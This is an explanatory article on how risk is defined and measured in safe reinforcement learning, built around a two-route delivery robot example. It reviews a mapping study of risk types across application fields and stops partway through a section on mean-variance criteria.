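# Risk in Safe Reinforcement Learning: Definitions, Measures and Types Across Application Domains

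## Why the average return is not enough

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. The method suits problems where people can state the goal but not how to reach it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where everyone knows what winning is but hardly anyone can say which move leads to it.

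Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and the consequences of an error depend on the application. A chess program may lose a game, but an inexperienced robot can wreck its own equipment, and a trading program can lose its owner's money. Safe reinforcement learning is the field that deals with these more harmful cases. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) mapped 72 papers and found that "risk", the field's central term, has no single meaning. Most of the meanings reflect dissatisfaction with the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning, which is an average.

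### Agents, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. So if a robot's battery charge affects what it can do next, the charge has to be part of the state.

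A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may name one action per state or give each action a probability. When the agent follows a policy through one run, it collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A small γ produces an agent that mostly pursues immediate rewards, and a γ near 1 gives future rewards more weight, as the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. With γ = 0.99, a reward or the penalty for a crash 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of what it would count for now.

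Discounting cannot help the agent identify dangerous actions, even when it is interpreted as a risk of death. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets it as an independent chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the agent falls into a "death" state and earns nothing from then on. With γ = 0.99, the chance is 1 percent per step. This chance is the same for a careful policy as for a reckless one, and the death state gives zero reward, with no added penalty.

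The return is a random quantity. The same policy, run twice in the same environment, can give two different totals, because the transitions involve chance. The standard objective turns this spread of possible totals into one number by taking the mean:

maximise over π: E[G], the expected return under π

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this criterion risk-neutral, because the variance of the return and every finer feature of its distribution drop out of the calculation. (Their wording needs some care: they define "return" as the expected sum, where most formulas need the word for the random total of one run.)

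### Two routes

Suppose that a delivery robot can cross a site by either of two routes. Route A is slow and certain and gives a return of 8 every time. Route B is shorter. With probability 0.95 the robot arrives early and the return is 10; with probability 0.05 it crashes and the return is −10. As an MDP this has a starting state, a goal state, a crash state and a single decision, so discounting plays no part. The expected return of route B is

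0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9.5 − 0.5 = 9

against 8 for route A. A risk-neutral agent takes route B. It would go on taking it at any crash probability below 10 percent, the point at which the two means are equal.

Route B is the right choice for some owners. A company that sends out a thousand cheap robots can expect a total return of about 9,000 on route B, with about 50 crashes, compared with 8,000 on route A. Over that many runs, the average return stays close to its expected value, and the time saved makes up for the crashed robots.

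The owner of one irreplaceable robot, however, has only about a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of completing 20 trips on route B without a crash. A crash on the third trip also prevents the remaining 17, and the figure of −10 may not include that loss. If the robot hits a person, faster deliveries elsewhere do not make up for the harm. García and Fernández note that an optimal policy, one with the highest expected return available, can still do badly on some runs, since maximising long-run reward does not necessarily prevent rare and very large losses.

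### Why not change the reward?

If a crash is worse than a reward of −10 implies, the designer has set the wrong reward and can lower it. In the two-route problem, a crash reward below −30 brings the mean return of route B below 8, so the risk-neutral agent switches to route A.

However, choosing a large enough penalty requires knowing how likely a crash is. To keep the robot off route B even when crashes happen only 2 percent of the time, the designer would have to set the crash reward below −90. The penalty would then be chosen to control the agent's behavior and would no longer measure how bad a crash is.

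*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that there is a more general obstacle. The paper starts from the common preference for a sure 5 over a gamble that pays 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the gamble has the higher mean, 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before, and assuming that the agent maximises the mean of the result. Skalse and Abate asked whether a designer can get the same effect in reinforcement learning by writing a new step-by-step reward whose total is a concave function of the old total.

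Their theorem rules it out under stated conditions. If two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory (every infinite sequence of states and actions) in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns must be related by G₁ = b·G₂ + a, with b positive. This relationship is linear, but risk aversion requires a concave utility function, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot produce any of the standard risk-averse utilities, whether exponential, isoelastic or quadratic. Informally, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much reward the agent has already received, while an ordinary reward function always has an optimal policy that ignores past rewards.

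Two of the theorem's assumptions affect how much it should worry a practitioner. The theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, including those that are impossible in a given environment. Skalse and Abate concede that a suitable reward can exist when the possible paths branch like a tree and never rejoin. The two-route problem has this structure, which is why a larger penalty solved it. But they argue that building such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to do without, and that the reward would not produce the same behaviour in other environments.

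The other assumption concerns what it means for a reward to express a task. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, then a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. This stricter requirement seems right for robots and other complex systems, where training seldom reaches the optimum and the designer has to use an imperfect policy. Reinforcement learning can still pursue risk-averse goals under their conclusion, but it needs algorithms built for the purpose, because adjusting the reward is generally not enough.

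### What safe reinforcement learning means

García and Fernández defined safe reinforcement learning in 2015 as learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable system performance, respect safety constraints, or both. These requirements can apply during learning, after deployment, or both. This broad definition keeps the expected return as the objective and treats safety as a feature of the problem, but it does not specify how to measure safety.

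They sorted the existing methods under it into two families. One family changes what the agent optimises. The agent may maximise its worst possible return, the mean return minus a penalty for risk, or the mean return subject to constraints, or it may use a measure from financial engineering. Any of these could make the robot prefer route A in the two-route problem.

In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mobile robot to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Its objective included the conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst fraction of outcomes. The robot collided less often than robots trained by risk-neutral methods and also reached its goal more often, probably because a robot that collides tends to miss its goal. This result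 comes from simulation and from one type of task, and caution can also lower the mean return. In the two-route example, choosing route A for its certainty gives up one unit of mean return.

The other family of methods keeps the objective the same and changes how the agent explores. An untrained agent has to try actions whose results it does not know. In a common method called ε-greedy, it takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. García and Fernández write that an agent learning to hover a helicopter this way may crash constantly. They add that such an agent has to visit a dangerous state before it can label the state dangerous, and it cannot recover from some states, such as a crash. To avoid those states altogether, the agent needs outside knowledge.

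That knowledge can come from a teacher's examples at the start, from a set of demonstrations, or from advice during training. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 competition used the first method, starting its search with neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies. The competition scored only performance after learning, so any reduction in crashes during learning was a by-product. Other methods keep the ordinary objective but use a measure of risk to decide which actions to try.

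García and Fernández acknowledge that the families overlap, since an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. Their classification is still useful because each family addresses a problem that the other can leave unsolved. A risk-averse objective does little for a robot that has to crash repeatedly before it learns what a crash is. Careful exploration can keep the robot unharmed throughout training but still produce a policy that takes route B.

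Later authors have changed the definition in different ways. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call the term "heavily overloaded" and count four uses: consistent performance, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people really want, and a way for humans to intervene. They keep the 2015 definition and also require the last two. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, narrow the definition to maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment. They report that the constrained MDP, which adds a separate cost signal and a limit on it, has become the prevalent formalism.

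A limit on expected cost still constrains only an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy the agent executes during learning to keep its expected cost below the limit, but states that single runs may exceed it.

### Chance and ignorance

The 5 percent figure was given in the two-route problem, but a real robot would have to estimate it. This introduces a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty.

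Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and remains however much the agent learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an example of each. Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric because even the best possible model can give only probabilities for heads and tails. Someone who speaks noSwahili may be just as unsure whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic because they can look the word up in a dictionary. In work on MDPs, according to the thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also called "internal" and "parametric" uncertainty, respectively.

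Route B involves both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric part is that even a robot that knows the crash probability is exactly 5 percent cannot tell whether its next trip will end in a crash. Now suppose a robot has driven route B ten times without crashing, as about 60 percent of robots would. Based on those trips, it would estimate a crash probability of zero and a steady return of 10. This mistake is epistemic, and no risk formula applied to the ten results will reveal it, because they include no bad outcome. More trips would improve the estimate, but after 200 the robot would have crashed about ten times, and its estimate would still have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

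*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes the same mixture for an unfamiliar coin. A thousand tosses would reveal its bias, but the next toss would be just as random as before.

The border between chance and lack of knowledge depends on how one models the situation. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. Similarly, if the crashes on route B all happen on patches of ice, they are chance events to a robot without an ice sensor. If the robot has the sensor and its state includes ice, it can predict and avoid many of them.

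Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesian statisticians often argue that the source of uncertainty does not matter when an agent must act now, because the decision depends only on the overall probabilities. This argument is weaker when the agent can postpone the decision or act to learn more, and reinforcement learning agents can usually act to learn more. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses epistemic uncertainty to guide exploration and aleatoric uncertainty to inform risk-sensitive choices. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that, after training, signs of unfamiliarity can indicate that the environment has changed.

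### Five representations of risk

Researchers have proposed several other ways to compare the routes when the mean return does not settle the choice. One is spread, or how far returns scatter around their mean, which is zero on route A and considerable on route B. Another is the tail, the bad end of the distribution, which here consists of the crashes, however good the other trips are. A third is to count crashes as a cost separate from the reward and set a limit on that cost. A fourth is to define risk as the chance of ever entering a dangerous state, here the crash. A fifth is the agent's ignorance about a route, which can be greatest on a route where nothing has gone wrong yet.

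## Definitions of risk and the types found in published studies

After choosing one of these five representations, a designer still has to decide which events it should cover. The crash on route B may be the only danger worth modelling, or the ice, a passing pedestrian and a worn steering motor may each need an entry. In a 2023 mapping study, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues examined which dangers researchers had included in their models. They had to define risk before counting these dangers, and their definition differs from those used elsewhere.

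### Risk outside reinforcement learning

Most formal definitions of risk combine how likely an event is with how bad it would be. Xu, Reniers and Yang (2024), in *A Multidisciplinary Review into the Evolution of Risk Concepts*, traced the concept of risk through nine disciplines, from mathematics to philosophy. They report that nearly all general frameworks for managing risk in organisations and governments use this combination.

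The crash on route B has a likelihood of 0.05 and its consequence is a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per trip. This product makes dangers easy to compare, but it doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. For example, a loss of 100 with a probability of 0.005 also gives an expected loss of 0.5.

In 1981, Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as a set of triplets, R = {⟨sᵢ, lᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, where sᵢ is a scenario, lᵢ its likelihood and xᵢ its consequences. This definition keeps the parts separate and, according to Xu and colleagues, had a profound influence on engineering. The set for route B would contain the crash, with a likelihood of 0.05 and a consequence of −10. A more careful analyst would add a collision with a pedestrian, which has its own likelihood and a far worse consequence. Engineers often lack the data to calculate such likelihoods, so experts have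 to estimate them.

In environmental and security science, the threat usually comes from outside the system, and researchers split the likelihood into exposure and susceptibility. For the robot, exposure would be how often it encounters ice, and susceptibility would be how easily its wheels slip.

By 1920 some economists identified risk with the dispersion of outcomes. Portfolio theory later equated it with volatility, so an unusually good year adds to the risk of an investment just as a bad one does. Frank Knight argued in 1921 for reserving the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure. In his usage, a robot faces a risk if it knows the crash probability is 5 percent, but not if it has never seen route B and has no way to measure the probability. Medical authors have often used the word more narrowly. One 2001 definition equates risk with the statistical probability of disease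 or death, leaving out severity because the choice of event already fixes it.

The ISO 31000 standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and its size depends on whose objectives are at stake. A company with a thousand cheap robots therefore faces a different risk from the owner of a single irreplaceable robot on the same route. Some engineers similarly argue that probability is only one way of describing uncertainty, and that an assessment should also record how good the knowledge behind the probability is.

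Route A carries no risk under any of these definitions, because its return is always 8.

Much of the theory in reinforcement learning follows economics in treating risk as a property of a distribution of outcomes. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) defines a risk measure as a function that assigns a number to every random quantity for a given attitude to risk, and adds that the precise meaning of "risk" depends on which function one uses. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues instead associate risk with particular events in the Markov decision process.

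### Outcomes, domain risks and exploration risks

The basic unit in these definitions of risk is the transition (s, a, s′), in which the agent is in state s, takes action a and ends up in state s′. An outcome, usually written O, is a set of such transitions. Each transition has a utility U, which in the simplest case is its immediate reward.

A domain risk is an outcome that chance could have improved. For every transition (s, a, s′) in O, the same action in the same state could have led to some other state s″, outside the outcome, with a higher utility:

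U(s, a, s′) < U(s, a, s″)

The crash on route B is an example. Route B leads either to the crash, worth −10, or to the goal, worth 10, and the robot cannot control which occurs. Learning cannot remove this risk as long as the robot uses the route.

This definition sets no minimum for either the loss or its probability. If route B sometimes yielded 9.9 instead of 10 because of a red light, the delay would also be a domain risk, as would a crash with a one-in-a-billion probability. Probability and severity, the two parts of the engineer's definition, are added only later, as attributes of the risk.

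An exploration risk depends on what the agent knows. Let K(s, a) measure the agent's knowledge of an action in a state. An outcome is an exploration risk if, for every transition in it,

K(s, a) < k and U(s, a, s′) < u

where k and u are thresholds. In words, the agent does not yet know the action well, and the result is undesirable. A pit in a deterministic world, where each action always has the same result, is the standard case. Stepping forward at the edge always ends in the pit, so chance could not have improved the result and the pit is not a domain risk. But an agent that has not yet learned where the pit is can still fall into it. Once it knows, it can walk around the pit, and the risk is gone. On route B, an untrained robot faces both kinds of risk at once.

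Which results count as risks depends on the threshold u. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues observe that for an agent with no knowledge, setting the threshold just above the highest utility in an outcome makes any domain risk an exploration risk as well. The same step would also make good results count as risks. With u = 11, an early arrival on route B, worth 10, would be an exploration risk for a new robot. Someone must therefore decide which results are undesirable before applying the formula.

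### Why the study drops policy risk

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also define a policy risk, which comes from choosing one action when another might have turned out better. Route A always gives a reward of 8, but the robot might have received 10 on route B. Route A is therefore a policy risk, although neither an engineer nor an economist would see any risk in it. Route B is also a policy risk, because a robot that crashes there would have done better on route A.

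They leave policy risks out of the rest of the study because these risks concern the final choice of policy, matter only in the last step of learning, and occur in every non-trivial problem. The last reason is the most persuasive, because a category that contains both routes cannot help anyone compare them or describe how one problem differs from another.

Without policy risk, however, the study's vocabulary has no term for the question of whether a policy with a sure 8 is better than one that gambles for a mean of 9. Its terms can be used to list the dangers on route B, but deciding whether those dangers outweigh the faster deliveries requires a risk measure or a limit on cost.

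A risk factor is an outcome, either a domain risk or an exploration risk, that a person defines from outside the model by grouping transitions that share a real-world feature, such as a cause, victim or worst case. For example, a walking robot can fall in thousands of different positions, and a researcher may treat them all as one factor, "the robot falls". Villalobos-Arias and colleagues list a self-driving car that crashes intentionally and one that crashes through imprecise controls as separate examples, even though the wrecks may look the same. They acknowledge that defining risk factors this way makes the concept partly subjective.

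A risk factor resembles the scenario in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet. The main difference is that risk factors include dangers that exist only because the agent lacks knowledge, which Knight would not have called risks.

### Seven attributes of a risk factor

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe each factor by giving it one value for each of seven attributes. The table applies these attributes to the crash on route B.

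| Attribute | What it records | Possible values | The crash on route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Main cause | Agent (primary), another actor (secondary), environment (tertiary) | Environment if ice is to blame, agent if the steering fails |
| Target | Main victim | Agent, another actor, environment | Agent |
| Severity | Worst harm to the target | None, low, medium, high, fatal | Fatal if the robot is beyond repair, otherwise medium or high |
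| Uncertainty | Whether knowledge alone can remove the danger | Epistemic only, or epistemic and aleatoric | Epistemic and aleatoric |
| Interference | Worst effect on the agent's goal | Reversible, irreversible, blocking | Blocking |
| Frequency | Average probability when the agent takes an action that allows it | Six bands from guaranteed (1) to very rare (below 0.01) | Rare (0.05) |
| Timing | When the loss of utility appears | Immediate, delayed | Immediate |

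A designer cannot determine a risk's source, target or severity from the MDP alone. A reward of −10, for example, could represent a robot hitting a wall or a child. The other four attributes follow, at least in principle, from the transitions.

Severity describes real-world harm, so failures in a grid puzzle or a video game have none. Low severity means inconvenience, such as having to sweep up broken glass. Medium severity means temporary damage, such as losses in an investment portfolio or the crash of a costly robot. High severity means permanent damage, such as bankruptcy or a lasting injury. Fatal severity covers both the death of a person and the destruction of a machine, so the scale has no separate level for loss of life.

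Interference describes the effect on the agent's task, and it can vary independently of severity. An agent that falls into a hole in a video game can no longer reach its goal, though nobody is hurt. After an irreversible factor, such as a penalty, the agent can still reach the goal but earns a smaller reward. A reversible factor, such as a slip that the next step can correct, does not affect the final result.

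Villalobos-Arias and colleagues have no category for purely aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance alone. They assume that every agent begins knowing nothing, so some of its uncertainty is always epistemic, meaning it comes from ignorance. A fixed obstacle creates only epistemic uncertainty, because an agent can learn its position and avoid it. If the obstacle moves at random, or the floor around it is slippery, there is also aleatoric uncertainty.

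They recommend that designers draw up such a profile before choosing an algorithm or a reward. They have no tested method and offer eleven questions instead. Some distinguish obstacles the agent meets while learning from those that remain afterwards. Others ask which situations the agent must avoid at all costs, whether anyone else is present, whether the agent can damage its surroundings, and whether its sensors and motors are precise. For the delivery robot, these questions would lead the designer to consider the pedestrian and the missing ice sensor, neither of which is in the two-route model.

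### What researchers counted as risk

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues searched AI-related venues for papers from January 2017 to August 2022. They cut 418 papers to 72 and read these to identify the risks in each problem, the field of application, and the technique for dealing with the risk. A systematic mapping describes what researchers have worked on, without pooling results to find out which method performs best.

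The 72 papers contained 178 risk factors, an average of 2.47 per paper. The main victim was the agent itself in 148 of them, the environment in 20, and another actor, such as a person or a second robot, in 10. Ten is a small number for a field often justified by the danger to human life. It may be an undercount, because each factor can have only one target. If a car crash damages the car and injures its passengers, the label includes only one of the two.

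The environment was the main cause of 151 factors. Sixty-seven factors had no severity because the experiment was abstract, with no real-world counterpart. Among the remaining 111, low and medium severity were the most common.

Of the 178 factors, 74 were irreversible and another 47 blocked the goal altogether. The harm was immediate in 127. Delayed harm is harder for an agent to trace back to its cause, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues name it as an area for future work.

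About half of the factors were epistemic only, so the researchers infer that safer exploration could mitigate roughly half of the risks an agent faces. That holds for the problems in the sample, many of which are simulations in which obstacles don't move and the agent can't slip. On a real building site, more of the risks would involve chance.

The figures for frequency need the most care. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues could not assign a frequency to 35 factors, and none of the other 143 had a probability below 0.01. One might conclude that safe reinforcement learning neglects rare disasters, but the attribute does not measure how often an event happens. Let Z be the set of all state-action pairs that can produce a transition in the outcome O. The frequency is then

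p = (1/|Z|) × the sum, over all (s, a) in Z and all s′ with (s, a, s′) in O, of P(s′ | s, a)

Frequency is the average chance of the event given that the agent has already taken an action that permits it. It does not depend on how often a policy takes that action. Stepping off a cliff has a frequency of 1, "guaranteed", even if the trained agent never goes near the edge. "Guaranteed" is the most common value for ten of the study's thirteen types of risk.

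Suppose the robot can cross an icy stretch fast, with a crash probability of 0.2, or slowly, with a probability of 0.02. The formula gives 0.11, which is "uncommon", whether the robot always drives fast or never does. The formula also does not account for the number of attempts. A danger with a probability of 0.009 at each step is "very rare", but an agent that faces it independently at 100 steps has about a 60 percent chance of meeting it at least once.

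Researchers in the sample seldom give any outcome of a single action a tiny probability. The sample does not show how rare the resulting accidents are over a whole run.

### Thirteen types

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues sorted the risk factors into thirteen types. Hazard states, the most common type with 36 factors, harm the agent but let it continue. Researchers often judge a method by how many times its agent enters one. Death states, with 32 factors, end the task in failure. Together, the two types make up 38 percent of the factors, and both are usually deterministic.

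Random transitions come next, with 22 factors. In these, the agent tries to do one thing but something else happens because the floor is slippery or its controls are imprecise. Random transitions are harmless by themselves, but next to a death state they can kill the agent by chance, even if it has learned to avoid that state.

A constraint is a rule imposed on the agent from outside, and breaking it brings a penalty. A cost is a disadvantage attached to a particular action. The agent should respect a constraint but may decide a cost is worth accepting. The study found 20 constraints and 16 costs.

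The variance type, with 10 factors, has a narrower meaning than variance in statistics. It covers actions whose immediate reward is random although the next state is always the same. Random starts change where an episode begins, and random objectives change where its goal is. An adversary is another actor that works against the agent, and state obfuscation means that the agent cannot be certain which state it is in. Pollution is lasting damage the agent does to its surroundings, often with a delayed effect on its own task. A "danger sense" gives the agent information about a threat, such as the distance to the nearest car. The domain-specific type covers software project management risks that fit no other type.

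These types differ in kind. Falling into a pit is a harmful event, a constraint is a way of formulating a problem, and a random start is a source of variation that may harm nobody. The danger sense helps the agent but always refers to some other factor, so an experiment with a car and a distance sensor adds two entries for one danger. The total of 178 is therefore better read as a count of the ingredients of risky problems than of dangers.

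### Types and techniques in each field

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues divided the 168 experiments in the 72 papers into five fields. Toy problems are small test cases such as grid worlds, in which an agent moves from square to square towards a goal. Engineering mainly covers the control of robots and other systems, and economics mainly covers trading and balancing portfolios. Medicine includes problems such as drug administration. Computer science covers Atari games, other complex games and the software projects. The next table gives the number of risk factors of each type.

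| Type | Toy problems | Engineering | Economics | Computer science | Medicine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard state | 18 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 36 |
| Death state | 12 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 32 |
| Random transition | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Constraint | 7 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Cost | 11 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Domain-specific | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Variance | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
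| Random start | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Danger sense | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Pollution | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Adversary | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Random objective | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| State obfuscation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All types | 78 | 63 | 7 | 28 | 2 | 178 |

Only the columns for toy problems and engineering contain enough factors to identify a pattern. In engineering, 42 of the 63 factors are hazard states, death states or constraints. This fits the kind of problem engineers study, in which a machine must avoid certain positions and stay within certain limits.

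The economics column has seven factors, none of them classed as variance. This is surprising, since economists have identified risk with dispersion for a century, but the labels probably explain it. The variance type requires the state to stay the same, and a change in share price changes the state of the market, so it counts as a random transition instead. According to the study's discussion, the few papers on economics and medicine do deal with the variability of outcomes, so the absence of variance from the column does not show that financial researchers ignore it.

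Half of the 28 factors in computer science come from software project management, an unusual application. The column therefore provides little information about games and even less about AI systems in general.

The study also sorted the papers by technique, using the classification that García and Fernández published in 2015. The methods in the first four rows below change what the agent optimises, and the others change how it explores. The table shows the number of papers for each method and field. A paper with experiments in two fields counts in both, so the row for constrained methods adds up to 22 although only 18 papers used them.

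| Technique | Toy problems | Engineering | Economics | Computer science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential function of the return | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum of return and risk | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Constraints | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Other optimisation criteria | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Knowledge supplied at the start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy learned from examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
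| Learner asks for help | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher gives advice | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Other teaching approaches | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploration guided by risk | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Constrained methods were the most common technique, but no economics paper used them. This could easily be due to chance, because the sample included so few economics papers. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues say that the samples for economics and medicine are too small to establish a pattern. They also warn against reading the toy column as advice, since many researchers use a grid world only to try out a method meant for something else.

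None of the reviewed papers optimised the worst case. The table has no separate row for conditional value at risk, so it does not show how often that measure was used. The 2015 classification groups several measures from finance with unrelated methods under "other optimisation criteria".

Of the 72 papers, 58 confined their experiments to one field. Nine of the others combined toy problems with engineering, the most common combination, usually by testing on a grid world and then on a simulated robot. Robot control was the most frequent experiment, with 62 instances in 22 papers, followed by grid worlds, with 42 instances in 26 papers. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that designing a technique for several fields is a major challenge. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that researchers seldom test a technique in a second field. It does not show that techniques fail when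 researchers do test them there.

### Limits of the sample and the labels

The choice of venues matters most for economics and medicine. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues had expected to find more work on risk in both, but a search of AI-related venues will miss much of what specialists publish in financial and clinical journals. Medical work certainly existed at the time, such as a 2020 study of safe reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment cited in the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues. The mapping is therefore a much better guide to what AI researchers treated as risk in these fields than to what economists and doctors did.

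The labels are another source of error, because Villalobos-Arias and colleagues assigned them by hand and several require judgement. A reader has to decide whether a simulated robot has any real-world severity, or whether a fall ends the task or only interrupts it. The reported results include no rate of agreement between readers. Relabelling three hazard states as death states would reverse the order of the top two types, but larger differences, such as 148 factors against 10, would remain even if readers disagreed on many labels.

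Other reviewers have documented this step more fully. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, checked each paper for 11 methodological pitfalls. Its reviewers had a remaining disagreement rate of 18.5 percent on the severity of the pitfalls, which they resolved by discussion. Severity is also a matter of judgement in the mapping study, so a similar rate there would not be surprising. For *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), two authors screened the literature independently. They also published their dataset, which lets others check the selection.

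The sample ends in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, so it does not cover how researchers model risk in the language models and software agents that companies have since trained with reinforcement learning.

### Reviews since the mapping study

Later reviews mostly classify methods or cover only one part of the field, so they can support or cast doubt on some of the findings but do not update the counts.

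They largely agree with it on engineering. The peer-reviewed journal article *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives autonomous driving and robotics as its examples of where safety concerns arise. Constraints have also remained prominent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is entirely about them, and the preprint by Kushwaha and colleagues also centres on them.

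Two other reviews also give some support to the finding that few factors involve other actors. In *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, a peer-reviewed review of 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed found that research on testing centres on single agents, though their subject is how to test such systems, not how to model risk. In the preprint *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues (2024) note that work with several agents has traditionally been risk-neutral. They found enough risk-sensitive work to fill a systematic review, which suggests that this has begun to change.

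Later literature suggests that the mapping's sample has a gap in finance. *Human–AI Collaboration in Risk- and Uncertainty-Aware Portfolio Reinforcement Learning*, by Khemlichi, Idrissi Khamlichi and Elhaj Ben Ali, is a systematic review in the journal *Information* devoted entirely to portfolio management, which supplied only a handful of the mapping's 178 factors.

*A Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, comes closest to the mapping in scope. It covers literature from 2018 to 2024 on finance, autonomous systems and healthcare. It recommends measures of variance and tail risk for financial portfolios, and constraints for autonomous driving and medical dosing. The recommendations for finance and driving fit the mapping's tables. The one for medicine does not, since the mapping's only medical entry used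 a weighted sum of return and risk, but a single paper is weak evidence against it. The review does not report how often researchers follow these recommendations.

The same preprint treats robust reinforcement learning as one of four main families. Robust methods look for a policy that performs well even under the worst plausible model of the environment. This is a form of the worst-case criterion, which Villalobos-Arias and colleagues did not find in any of their 72 papers. Researchers were developing such methods well before 2022, so the mapping probably lacks them because of how Villalobos-Arias and colleagues searched for and selected papers.

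## Variance, exponential utility and the worst case

The oldest alternatives to the mean return come from finance and control theory. They use only the returns, without a separate cost signal or a list of dangerous states. Mean-variance and exponential criteria lower a policy's score when its returns vary, while the worst-case criterion depends only on the lowest return.

### Mean minus variance

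In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed choosing investments by the mean and variance of their returns. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In reinforcement learning his proposal becomes

maximise over π: E[G] − λ × Var(G)

where λ is zero or more and sets how much mean return the designer will give up for steadier results.

On route B, an early arrival is 1 above the mean of 9 and a crash is 19 below it, so

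Var(G) = 0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 19² = 0.95 + 18.05 = 19

Route B therefore scores 9 − 19λ. Route A has no variance and scores 8, so it scores higher than Route B when λ exceeds 1/19, or about 0.053. The crash accounts for 95 percent of the variance, which is why the penalty works well here. The right λ depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the variance grows a hundredfold, and λ must be a tenth as large to give the same choice.

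García and Fernández object that variance penalises good surprises as much as bad ones, and that it can understate the danger from rare, severe events. Two more imaginary routes show both problems. Route C returns 8 on 95 percent of trips and 28 on the other 5 percent. Route D returns about 9.14 on 999 trips out of 1,000 and about −129 on the other. Both have the same mean and variance as route B, so all three score the same for any value of λ. With λ = 0.1, they each score 7.1, which is lower than route A's score. Rejecting route C is plainly a mistake, because it never returns less than route A and sometimes returns far more.

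Neither objection matters if returns follow a normal distribution, since the mean and variance then determine the whole distribution. Sato and colleagues made this assumption in a 2002 learning method, but García and Fernández say it fails in most situations. It fails, for example, when a robot either reaches its destination or crashes.

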